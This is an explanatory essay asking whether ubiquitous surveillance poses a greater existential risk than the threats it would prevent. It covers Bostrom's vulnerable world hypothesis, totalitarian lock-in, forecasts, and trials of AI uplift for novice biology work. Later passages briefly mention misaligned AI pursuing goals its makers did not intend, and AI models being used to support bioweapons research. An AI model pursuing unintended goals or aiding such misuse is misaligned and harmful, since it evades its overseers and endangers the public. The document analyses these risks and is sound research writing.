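# Is ubiquitous surveillance a greater existential risk than the threats it would prevent?

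## What exactly is being compared?

Philosophers who study threats to humanity's survival have described two outcomes with opposite implications for how closely governments should watch people. In one, a single person makes and releases a virus, and the resulting pandemic ends civilization. In the other, a police state takes over the world and nobody can ever remove it. A monitoring system thorough enough to catch the person with the virus might prevent the pandemic, but it might also make the police state permanent if the wrong people controlled it.

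Both worries predate the debate about trading one off against the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) listed a "doomsday virus" that spreads unnoticed for a long time before it kills, and that a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" might one day create. As a precedent, he cited Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unprotected animal and half of the vaccinated ones. The work soon appeared in the open scientific literature. Bostrom's list also included a world government that used advanced surveillance or mind control to protect itself against revolt.

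The economist Bryan Caplan opened the argument over the trade-off in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He warned that fear of catastrophe could push countries into a world government that later turned totalitarian. Bostrom made the opposing case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), arguing that some future invention might leave civilization with no general protection except constant monitoring of everyone.

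### Ubiquitous surveillance

Ubiquitous surveillance means continuous monitoring of nearly everyone's actions, with the ability to intervene at once. Its purpose is preventive policing, which means stopping people before they carry out a prohibited act rather than punishing them afterwards. A camera network that records everything but that police consult only after a crime falls outside this definition, because by then a released virus, for example, would already be spreading. Bostrom's standard requires a state to make it "virtually impossible" for any individual or small group to carry out acts that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes. He illustrates it with a tag that everyone wears around the neck. The tag carries cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers are on call to intervene.

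Much of what people call surveillance is far from ubiquitous. A targeted warrant lets investigators watch or search one person because some evidence already points to that person. The writer Robert Wright, whom Caplan quotes, had this sort of power in mind when he asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their lives or over their freezers. International inspectors might search a freezer for anthrax if evidence cast suspicion on its owner. That is a mild intrusion, but such searches would miss an attacker who gave nobody any cause for suspicion.

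Monitoring laboratories and materials targets a bottleneck, so it doesn't require watching the general population. In 2004 the biologist George Church proposed that companies selling made-to-order DNA install software to compare each order with a list of known pathogens. A chapter on biotechnology in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume reports that a number of suppliers had already adopted such screening. Bostrom recommends starting with measures like this, along with background checks on laboratory staff and better tracking of equipment. These measures work only while an attacker needs something scarce, so they would fail if an attack required only common kitchen ingredients.

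Existing mass surveillance is broad but partial, and it rarely comes with the power to interrupt an act in progress. Governments and companies hold phone, location and video records on enormous numbers of people, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that AI is already used for video surveillance. But as Bostrom points out, states that try hard to prevent murder still have murders.

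Julian Sanchez, in a passage that Bostrom quotes, imagined a hybrid that is harder to classify, with compulsory cameras in people's homes that the authorities could activate only with a warrant. This combines the legal rule of a targeted search with the hardware of ubiquitous surveillance, and a later government could keep the hardware and drop the rule. Bostrom calls a system that a state builds and then leaves on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". It makes sense to count such a system as ubiquitous surveillance here, because it gives a would-be tyrant the necessary capacity, however sparingly its builders used it.

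### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. The word "existential" is a little misleading, since the definition includes disasters that people survive. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) has some sympathy with this objection and keeps the word only for continuity with earlier writing.

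The wide definition rests on an argument about why extinction is so bad. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, takes it from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see a bigger difference between the first two. He thought the difference between the last two was much greater, because only killing everyone would end a history that could continue for another billion years. Bostrom estimates that such a future would contain roughly 10<sup>16</sup> lives, assuming a billion people are alive at any one time and each lives about a century.

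On that view, most of the harm of extinction is the loss of a good future. A regime that permanently blocked a good future would do much of the same harm even if everyone stayed alive, which is why Bostrom calls the outcomes short of extinction "of comparable seriousness". In his classification, a world police state could count as "permanent stagnation" if it halted technological progress for good, or as "flawed realization" if technology matured under dismal arrangements that nobody could feasibly fix. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts catastrophes more simply, by whether humanity gets stuck in a world without humans, a world without civilization, or an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form".

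Whether a totalitarian regime counts as an existential catastrophe depends almost entirely on whether it is permanent. Bostrom's 2002 paper classes a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as an "endurable" disaster, extremely horrible but not existential, since humanity could eventually recover. Greaves points out that shortly after a global totalitarian takeover, nobody could know for certain that it was permanent. If the definition depends only on actual outcomes, nobody could then say for certain that an existential catastrophe had occurred. She therefore explores definitions based on the loss of expected value, meaning the value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. A takeover that looked very likely to last would count immediately under such a definition.

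The argument from lost future lives also depends on the view that it is a great loss when people who might have lived never come into existence. Many people reject that view, and without it extinction looks less bad than Bostrom estimates. The case against tyranny does not depend on it in the same way, because the victims of tyranny do exist. Greaves observes that people who doubt that early extinction would be enormously bad are still likely to regard a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe of the relevant size.

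The threshold used in the case for surveillance can also mislead, because it includes disasters from which humanity could recover, unlike a permanent tyranny. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is mostly about what Bostrom calls civilizational devastation, which he defines as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. This threshold is high. By his reckoning, the two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of the population. But it is still much lower than the threshold for existential catastrophe, and Bostrom gives the existential version of his hypothesis a separate name. A pandemic that killed one person in five would be devastation in his sense, but the survivors could probably rebuild.

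### Totalitarianism, lock-in and capture

A totalitarian government seeks to control every part of its subjects' lives and tolerates no independent organizations. Caplan takes his list of its features from the historian Richard Pipes: an official ideology that covers everything, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of communications and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. Most dictatorships do not go this far. Caplan says China remained a dictatorship after Mao's death in 1976 but became authoritarian rather than totalitarian, as the new leadership let people resume relatively normal lives.

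Pipes's list does not name surveillance. A totalitarian regime would want surveillance, but a state could have it without being totalitarian. For example, a government that watched everyone but intervened only against mass murder would not be totalitarian under this definition.

Stable totalitarianism is totalitarian rule over all or much of humanity that lasts for many centuries or forever. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, come to dominate at least a substantial part of the world, and then entrench itself indefinitely. Totalitarian regimes have emerged repeatedly, but none has come close to the other two steps. The Nazis ruled Germany for twelve years, and the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four, murdering about a quarter of the population.

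Caplan, summarizing his chapter for Econlib (2008), asked about a world totalitarian government that lasts a thousand years or more. That is far beyond anything in the historical record, but only a millionth of the billion years Parfit had in mind. A tyranny that collapsed after a thousand years and left humanity able to recover would be stable totalitarianism but not an existential catastrophe. The two ideas overlap, and writers on the subject easily slip from one to the other.

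Lock-in, a state in which institutions or values can no longer be changed, turns a long tyranny into a permanent one. People who study technology often use the word more loosely. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for instance, it refers to the processes, such as sunk costs and organisational routine, that make a choice difficult to reverse. An existential catastrophe requires change to be close to impossible, not just difficult. Value lock-in occurs when a society's values can no longer change, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asks readers to imagine that people in the 1960s had trained advanced AI systems with moral defects that many at the time would not have noticed. If those systems had then shaped the world, the errors of that decade might have persisted after everyone who made them had died.

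Capture happens when people take control of a system, legally or by force, and use it for their own ends. It is how a monitoring system built for good reasons could become the tyranny that critics fear. Bostrom concedes that if a sufficiently pernicious ideology or special interest took over a world government, "it could be game over for political progress". 80,000 Hours adds that capture need not be violent, since totalitarians have taken control of democracies from within before. But capture alone falls far short of existential catastrophe. The new controllers might only want money or another term in office. Even if they wanted total power, they might not keep it. Some totalitarian regimes still stand, but all the others eventually lost total power or softened.

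### Four unknowns and three claims

With these terms in place, the comparison comes down to four quantities that nobody knows:

1. how likely it is that individuals or small groups will cause an existential catastrophe if nobody builds a system of ubiquitous surveillance;
2. how much of that danger the system would stop;
3. how much the system would raise the chance of permanent tyranny;
4. how bad that tyranny would be, and how lasting, compared with the catastrophes the system was meant to prevent.

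Surveillance is the greater existential risk if it creates more risk than it removes. The risk it removes is the likelihood of the threats multiplied by the share of them it would stop. The risk it creates is the added chance of tyranny multiplied by how bad that tyranny would be.

This sum should include only the change that surveillance makes to the chance of tyranny, because a permanent tyranny might arise even in a world that had never built a monitoring system for benign reasons. The change could in principle go either way. Bostrom suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might even lower the risk, by forestalling a more dangerous one that a government would otherwise rush through in a crisis, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that better surveillance could expose people plotting a coup. The quantities in the sum also affect one another. Caplan observes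 that subjects of totalitarian regimes are afraid to pass on bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A monitoring system might therefore become worse at averting disasters once tyrants controlled it.

People who argue about ubiquitous surveillance often fail to separate three claims: that it is harmful, that it is an existential risk, and that it is a greater existential risk than the threats it would prevent. The first is the easiest to support. Evidence that people give up lawful speech or reading when they know they are being watched would be enough, and Bostrom accepts that people who thought everything they did was on the record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional". The second claim is much stronger because it needs a believable route from the surveillance system to permanent tyranny. Someone could accept both claims and still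 want the system built because they think the alternative is worse. Only the third claim addresses that position, and defending it requires some view on all four unknowns.

Neither of the writers who started the debate went quite that far. Caplan wrote that unifying the world's countries might be "the greater threat", but he was arguing against world government, and he doubted that better surveillance alone would make totalitarianism last longer. He also accepted that a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action. Bostrom says that his paper offers no judgment on the overall balance. 80,000 Hours describes both dangers and says it is unsure how to trade them off.

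## What is the case for watching everyone?

The case for ubiquitous surveillance starts with a guess that people may someday invent a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom calls such a technology a black ball, because he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), some have been grey (harmful or mixed), and none have been black. He attributes this to luck, because he sees no sign that people have been especially careful about what they invent. People also can't un-invent a technology, so a single black ball could be enough to destroy civilization.

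### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, after reading that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to produce, which helps explain why only nine states have nuclear weapons.

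Szilard could have tried to keep the discovery quiet, but other physicists would eventually have had the same idea, and he couldn't have persuaded them to stop publishing without telling them why. If President Roosevelt had banned nuclear physics, the expelled students would have guessed at the reason, and some would have guessed correctly. Once a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have seized batteries and banned glass, but broken glass would still have been everywhere. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people flee the cities and the authorities execute anyone they catch with forbidden materials. Informants and police raids keep every community under close watch, so surveillance arrives anyway, but too late to save the cities.

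### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom generalizes from this story. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is his name for the present world order, which he says has three features:

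- States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No institution can reliably solve global problems when countries' vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many people act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

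Bostrom deliberately set the threshold for devastation below extinction, at 15 percent of humanity dead or a comparable economic collapse. He thinks even people very suspicious of government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

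The apocalyptic residual doesn't have to be large. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, or over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. He gives no data for this figure, but the argument would still hold with a much smaller one. If each of N people has an independent chance p of using a weapon that could end civilization, the chance that at least one of them uses it is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. If p is one in a billion and N is 8 billion, that chance is over 99.9 percent. But if only 10,000 trained specialists could make the weapon, the same p would give a chance of one in 100,000. So the argument depends much more on how easy the weapon is to make than on how wicked people are.

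Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. Surveillance is central to only one of them.

| Type | What goes wrong | Illustration | What surveillance within each country could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Catch people while they are preparing |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the enemy can't answer | Little, and it might make matters worse |
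| 2b | Very many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to devastation | Global warming of 15 or 20°C | Usually little, since governments can punish polluters afterwards |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that accidentally destroys the planet | Almost nothing, since nobody is plotting |

Type 1 also includes weapons that are fairly hard to make, if they are destructive enough. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device, and thinks most cities would probably escape destruction. But if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he expects civilization would fall within a few years. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

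Type 2a risks come from the same states that would do the watching. The bloodiest wars depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their populations, so Bostrom thinks stronger social control could well increase these risks. A comparison with the risk of tyranny should therefore credit surveillance mainly with reducing Type 1 risks.

### Why milder measures might not be enough

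Halting all technological development would remove the danger, but Bostrom thinks a halt is unrealistic and would itself amount to an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. He prefers to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, an approach called differential technological development. This could gain valuable time, but it would not solve the problem if defence remained much harder than attack once both had matured.

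Secrecy fails because other people can make the same discovery, which is why Szilard's would have failed. Controls on materials work well for uranium but would not work for glass. Deterrence works on people who fear punishment, but members of the apocalyptic residual would go ahead even if they were certain to be caught.

Bostrom estimates that changing enough people's motives to halve the apocalyptic residual would cut Type 1 risk by only about 5 or 10 percent. He reasons that nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand, how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose that the residual has 8,000 members and that devastation might take anywhere from one attacker to all 8,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting the residual to 4,000 would help only if devastation took more than 4,000 attackers, and the chance of that is about 8 percent.

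The remaining option is to stop people in the act. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require extremely effective preventive policing and global governance strong enough to restrain states, though he accepts that narrower measures would deal with many particular threats.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom calls his imagined version of such policing the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears the tag described in the previous section. It continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. People who ignore repeated warnings may face arrest.

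Wearers may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, including most buildings. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until investigators need them. AI and human supervisors check the officers for abuse. Bostrom named the device a "freedom tag" to remind readers of the full range of ways a government could use it.

Bostrom thinks the system may soon be affordable. He calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that is about $1.1 trillion a year, which is under 1 percent only if world GDP is adjusted for differences in local prices. He also assumes the $140 figure rather than adding up the cost of the tags, the computing and the officers. He suggests that the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary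 crimes, but that would mean using it for far more than preventing mass murder.

He says that whether the system would catch plotters in time depends on how long they need to prepare, how visible their preparations are, and how much these look like innocent activity. He also considers a cruder policy of locking up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 percent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A limited version of the Panopticon that tagged only people on a list of suspects might then look like the humane option.

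### Building it early, and everywhere

Bostrom argues against waiting for a specific threat before building such a system, because a reliable one would take many years to build and the warning might come only days or hours ahead. He imagines a biology laboratory publishing a result in a leading journal, and a blogger explaining a week later how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. He also doubts that a visible danger would be enough to make governments act. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real possibility, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

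He suggests building the system in advance but leaving most of its powers unused. He admits that even on standby it might make oppression more likely, but he hopes that technical and institutional safeguards could reduce that risk, and that a careful project might pre-empt a worse one.

However, a standby system helps only if the authorities learn of the danger before anyone exploits it, as they might if the method were published in a blog post. If the first person to discover the method is also the first to use it, only a system that is already running could stop them. Anyone who takes short warning times seriously therefore has a reason to keep the system on all the time, which is what most worries critics of the system.

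The system would also have to cover every country. Bostrom argues that if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means of preventing it. A country that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it was otherwise well run. Other states would have grounds for complaint. Under his hypothesis, either an effective global institution or a single dominant superpower could force the country to comply. A power that no country can refuse is close to the world government that Caplan feared.

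Bostrom says the hypothesis provides a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not recommend building such a system or give an overall verdict, and he says he has left out most of the case against it because it is already well known. He concedes that better social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on every part of life, leaving people with unpopular beliefs or unusual lifestyles no anonymity.

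### A libertarian version

The libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer made a similar point in a 2020 blog post, *The Case for Tyranny*. He called it an argument against liberty that is hard to answer, and asked readers to find the flaw.

Huemer begins, as Bostrom does, with the future lives that extinction would prevent. He puts them at 100 trillion, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 100 million lives. He claims that nearly every technology becomes more powerful and cheaper to use as it advances, and that people can almost always use it to do harm. For instance, a device that let ordinary people design a cuter kitten might also let them design a virus as transmissible as Covid-19 and as deadly as AIDS. He thinks this trend ends with one person being able to destroy everything cheaply and easily, and that at least one of the world's 8 billion people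 would do it.

Huemer argues that everyone may have to be watched closely at all times, so that others can step in as soon as somebody starts trying to destroy the world. He says this applies "especially" to government officials. The title is partly a joke, since he sees no interesting argument for concentration camps or for banning criticism of the government. He lists constant monitoring as his third option, then leaves a fourth blank for "a better alternative" and asks someone to fill it in.

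Huemer's argument is simpler than Bostrom's, but it assumes that today's trends will continue until there is a weapon anyone can use, and that no defence will keep pace. Bostrom claims only that this might happen. However, Huemer shows that somebody can value liberty highly, distrust the state and still be drawn to the argument.

### Do enough people want mass death?

Very few people want to kill everyone. Most terrorists want something else, such as territory or a change of government, and a state can sometimes deter or bargain with them. Critics of the hypothesis add that people who want destruction for its own sake are rarer still, and probably less competent. The record so far gives this objection some support. Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, which is far short of devastation.

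The usual reply is that technology could make skill unnecessary. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could raise a "disturbed loner" to the level of a PhD virologist, according to Gizmodo. In excerpts published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he also says that such people are unpredictable and irrational almost by definition, and that unskilled attackers might gain the most from AI that makes mass killing easier.

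This answers the point about competence, but it is a forecast, and it concerns killing many people rather than everyone. Somebody who wants to kill strangers may not want to kill their own family. The residual that matters for extinction must therefore be smaller than the one for Bostrom's lower threshold, and nobody has a good estimate of either. The distinction is less reassuring if the weapon is a contagious pathogen, because an attacker who meant to kill thousands would have no way to contain it.

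Trying to change people's motives runs into the same problem of numbers. When a reader mentioned a proposal to improve human morality, perhaps by genetic means, Huemer replied that some people kill themselves or choose celibacy even though evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, and that murders still happen in cultures that teach people not to murder. Genes and culture can make an act rare, but he doubts they could make it rare enough if 8 billion people each had the power to destroy the rest.

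### Could specific remedies work instead?

Dangerous technologies often have their own remedies. Better vaccines and protective equipment, for example, could reduce the harm from an engineered pandemic without anyone watching the population. Whether an invention is a black ball therefore depends on what other technologies and institutions exist when it arrives. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that fire is much less dangerous in a society that has fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building laws.

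Bostrom allows for this, since he says a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable. The disagreement is about how often protection will arrive in time. Huemer is pessimistic because destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. He recalls that when the Soviet Union considered building a missile defence system, US defence secretary Robert McNamara said the United States would build more missiles, and the Soviets dropped the idea. A defence must also reach nearly everyone, since an attacker may need to succeed only once.

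But one example from the arms race can't show that attackers will always have the advantage in biology. The objection weakens the case for surveillance but doesn't refute it, because there may be technologies for which defences come too late or cost too much, and for which monitoring laboratories and suppliers would also fail. If there are none, watching everyone is unnecessary.

Settling other planets would be a more general solution, since no single attack could then easily reach everyone. Huemer agrees, but thinks humanity is much closer to building weapons that could destroy the world than to settling other planets permanently.

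### Are states the likelier destroyers?

Critics also object that governments have killed far more people than lone fanatics have, so giving them more power for safety's sake makes little sense. They add that the rulers of a global surveillance state would want the most dangerous weapons for themselves. Bostrom does suggest that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal in case anyone tried to break away.

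Huemer accepts the historical claim. He writes that killing more than a few thousand people has until now required a government, and he worries that an American president can order a nuclear first strike at any time. When a reader called the state itself an existential risk, he replied that this was "certainly true" but did nothing about the danger from crazy individuals. He wants a solution to both. History can't show that individuals will remain less dangerous than governments, because individuals have never had weapons of this kind. But governments have done more harm so far, so anyone defending ubiquitous surveillance has to explain why a government with much greater powers would behave better than past ones.

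### Could people look into the urn?

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks that drawing blindly from an urn is a poor model of real technology, which engineers develop step by step from things they already understand. He proposes mapping the space of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He says a good mechanic can see which parts of a car are likely to fail without knowing every part. He answers the objection that the task is hopelessly complex by pointing out that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible, though he admits this doesn't prove the map is feasible.

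The map might also be dangerous, because attackers could use its list of black balls to decide where to look. Its makers would therefore face Szilard's dilemma on a larger scale. Nielsen gives the example of Ted Taylor, a weapons designer who told a journalist that there was a very simple way to make a crude nuclear bomb, but refused to describe it fully. The physicist Peter Zimmerman worked out the design after reading the interview. Fortunately, nobody knows an easy way to make the plutonium compound it needs.

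Ćirković's second objection is that oppression creates the people whom surveillance is supposed to stop. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. He fears a vicious circle in which surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people. The idea is believable, but a novel is thin evidence of the effect's size. By Bostrom's reasoning, even doubling the apocalyptic residual might raise Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, so the effect would have to be very strong to defeat an otherwise effective system.

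The hypothesis is also conditional, since it begins "if technological development continues". *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, objects to the field's apparent belief that technology follows a fixed course, and warns of "response risk", the danger from the remedies. Bostrom can reply that he favours slowing particular technologies. Still, each dangerous line of research that governments manage to close weakens the case for watching everyone.

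### How likely is the hypothesis?

None of this settles whether a black ball exists. Nielsen contrasts the vulnerable world with a "Friendly World", in which such technologies are extremely unlikely to appear even under today's loose governance. He thinks many scientists assume they live in the friendly one without arguing for it. He finds their confidence hasty, because dangers in nature have gone unnoticed before. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said he spoke as an expert in explosives when he predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

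Nielsen also imagines a planet with magnesium sand and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, where ordinary fires never start. Its inhabitants would have no reason to fear fire until they learned enough chemistry to make oxygen and a strong spark. Magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so the first fire might spread across the planet. He has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a civilization could be vulnerable despite a long record of safety.

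Nielsen doesn't think anyone can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way, since it concerns all possible future technologies. Even building a doomsday device would show only that one was possible, not that its discovery had been nearly inevitable. This weakens the case for surveillance, which depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously, but considers Bostrom's remedy extreme and best reserved for a world in which the hypothesis is very likely true and a catastrophic technology is imminent. He suspects that there are other solutions, though he doesn't yet know which is the most promising. For now, he wants researchers to find out whether surveillance could suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have today.

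## How much of the danger could surveillance stop?

Published figures for existential risk are judgments, because nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Ord's are the best known, and in 2020 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six.

The Forecasting Research Institute got lower estimates from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting ordinary political and economic events. They forecast alone and then in teams, and the organizers encouraged them to persuade one another. Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) that few changed their minds.

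| Threat | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Tournament experts: extinction by 2100 (median) | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because Ord also counts permanent collapse and dystopia. But that can't explain why the experts' figure for engineered pandemics is a hundred times the superforecasters'. The gap is smaller for lesser disasters, which are closer to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The experts gave a 3 percent chance of an engineered pathogen that kills a tenth of humanity within five years, and the superforecasters gave 0.8 percent.

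In 2025 the same institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about a much smaller disaster, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also guarded their models well and governments made DNA suppliers screen their orders. If those forecasts are about right, targeted measures would remove nearly all the risk that AI adds, without anyone watching the public. These measures may work less well against the few attackers who could threaten civilization, because those attackers would probably be the most capable.

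### What AI adds for now

An AI model's high score on a troubleshooting test doesn't mean that a beginner could use its advice in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. For eight weeks the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

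Only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted 27 and 12 percent. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. AI users got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though anything from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase was plausible. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build. The models are now well over a year old,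 so the trial can't show what a novice could do with the models of late 2026.

For newer models, the main public evidence comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic uses two thresholds, one for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. Anthropic came to the same view of the more powerful Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

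In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the November results. Teams had 16 hours for a difficult task, and graders thought reproducing their work without the model would take 15 working days. However, no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model still overestimated how novel its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but doubts that tests like these would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the previous model, Mythos 5.1, found that most of Anthropic's case rested on such failures of judgment, which a later model might not share.

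AI may also help people whom surveillance is poorly suited to catching. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5, an earlier model, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards. Such actors are more likely to be states and organized groups than the "disturbed loner" Amodei worried about. Companies can also control how their models are used instead of watching the population. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a public version with strong biology safeguards and a less restricted version that organizations can apply to use. These controls stop working once attackers can run an equally capable model on their own computers.

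### Which threats would monitoring reach?

Watching individuals is most useful against lone attackers. They may tell nobody their plans, so informants and phone taps can miss them, but they have to do the physical work themselves, and a camera could record it. Small groups are easier to catch by ordinary means because their members have to recruit, pay and talk to one another, so ubiquitous surveillance would add less to what the police can already do.

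Accidents involve no plot for surveillance to uncover. Cameras in a laboratory might show somebody skipping a safety check, but that is a reason to monitor laboratories rather than homes. In 1979 a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, killing more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat until the Soviet Union collapsed. The Soviet state watched its citizens closely, but it was running the dangerous programme itself and hiding it.

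If each government ran its own surveillance system, that system would not stop the government's own laboratories. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) notes that the Soviet programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox. No terrorist group has come close to that. *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. One of the users was a foreign military laboratory studying a mosquito-borne virus, according to *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude* (Barmann, 2026).

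Jebari and Adler think wars and arms races between great powers pose a much greater risk of extinction than terrorism does. In their view, only great powers are likely to use enough weapons of mass destruction to threaten the species, and even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan with their present arsenals probably wouldn't do so. They propose world institutions that can settle disputes, which would not require watching private individuals. Their argument about scale is less convincing for pathogens than for bombs, because a contagious pathogen multiplies by itself and an attacker might need only a little of it.

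Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, is the largest threat in all three columns of the table. Monitoring people could help catch someone training a forbidden system in secret, but a company could also build misaligned AI openly while trying to make it safe. Inspectors would learn more from watching data centres and the AI systems themselves than from watching people.

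All this limits how much existential risk ubiquitous surveillance could remove. On Ord's figures, engineered pandemics account for about a fifth of the total. If individuals and small groups were responsible for half of that, which is only a guess, a perfect system would have about a one in 60 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. On the superforecasters' figures for extinction, the same guess gives one in 20,000. Unforeseen technologies could raise either estimate. Ord puts the risk from unforeseen human-made threats at another one in 30, and Bostrom wants general protection against them.

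### The arithmetic of finding a few plotters

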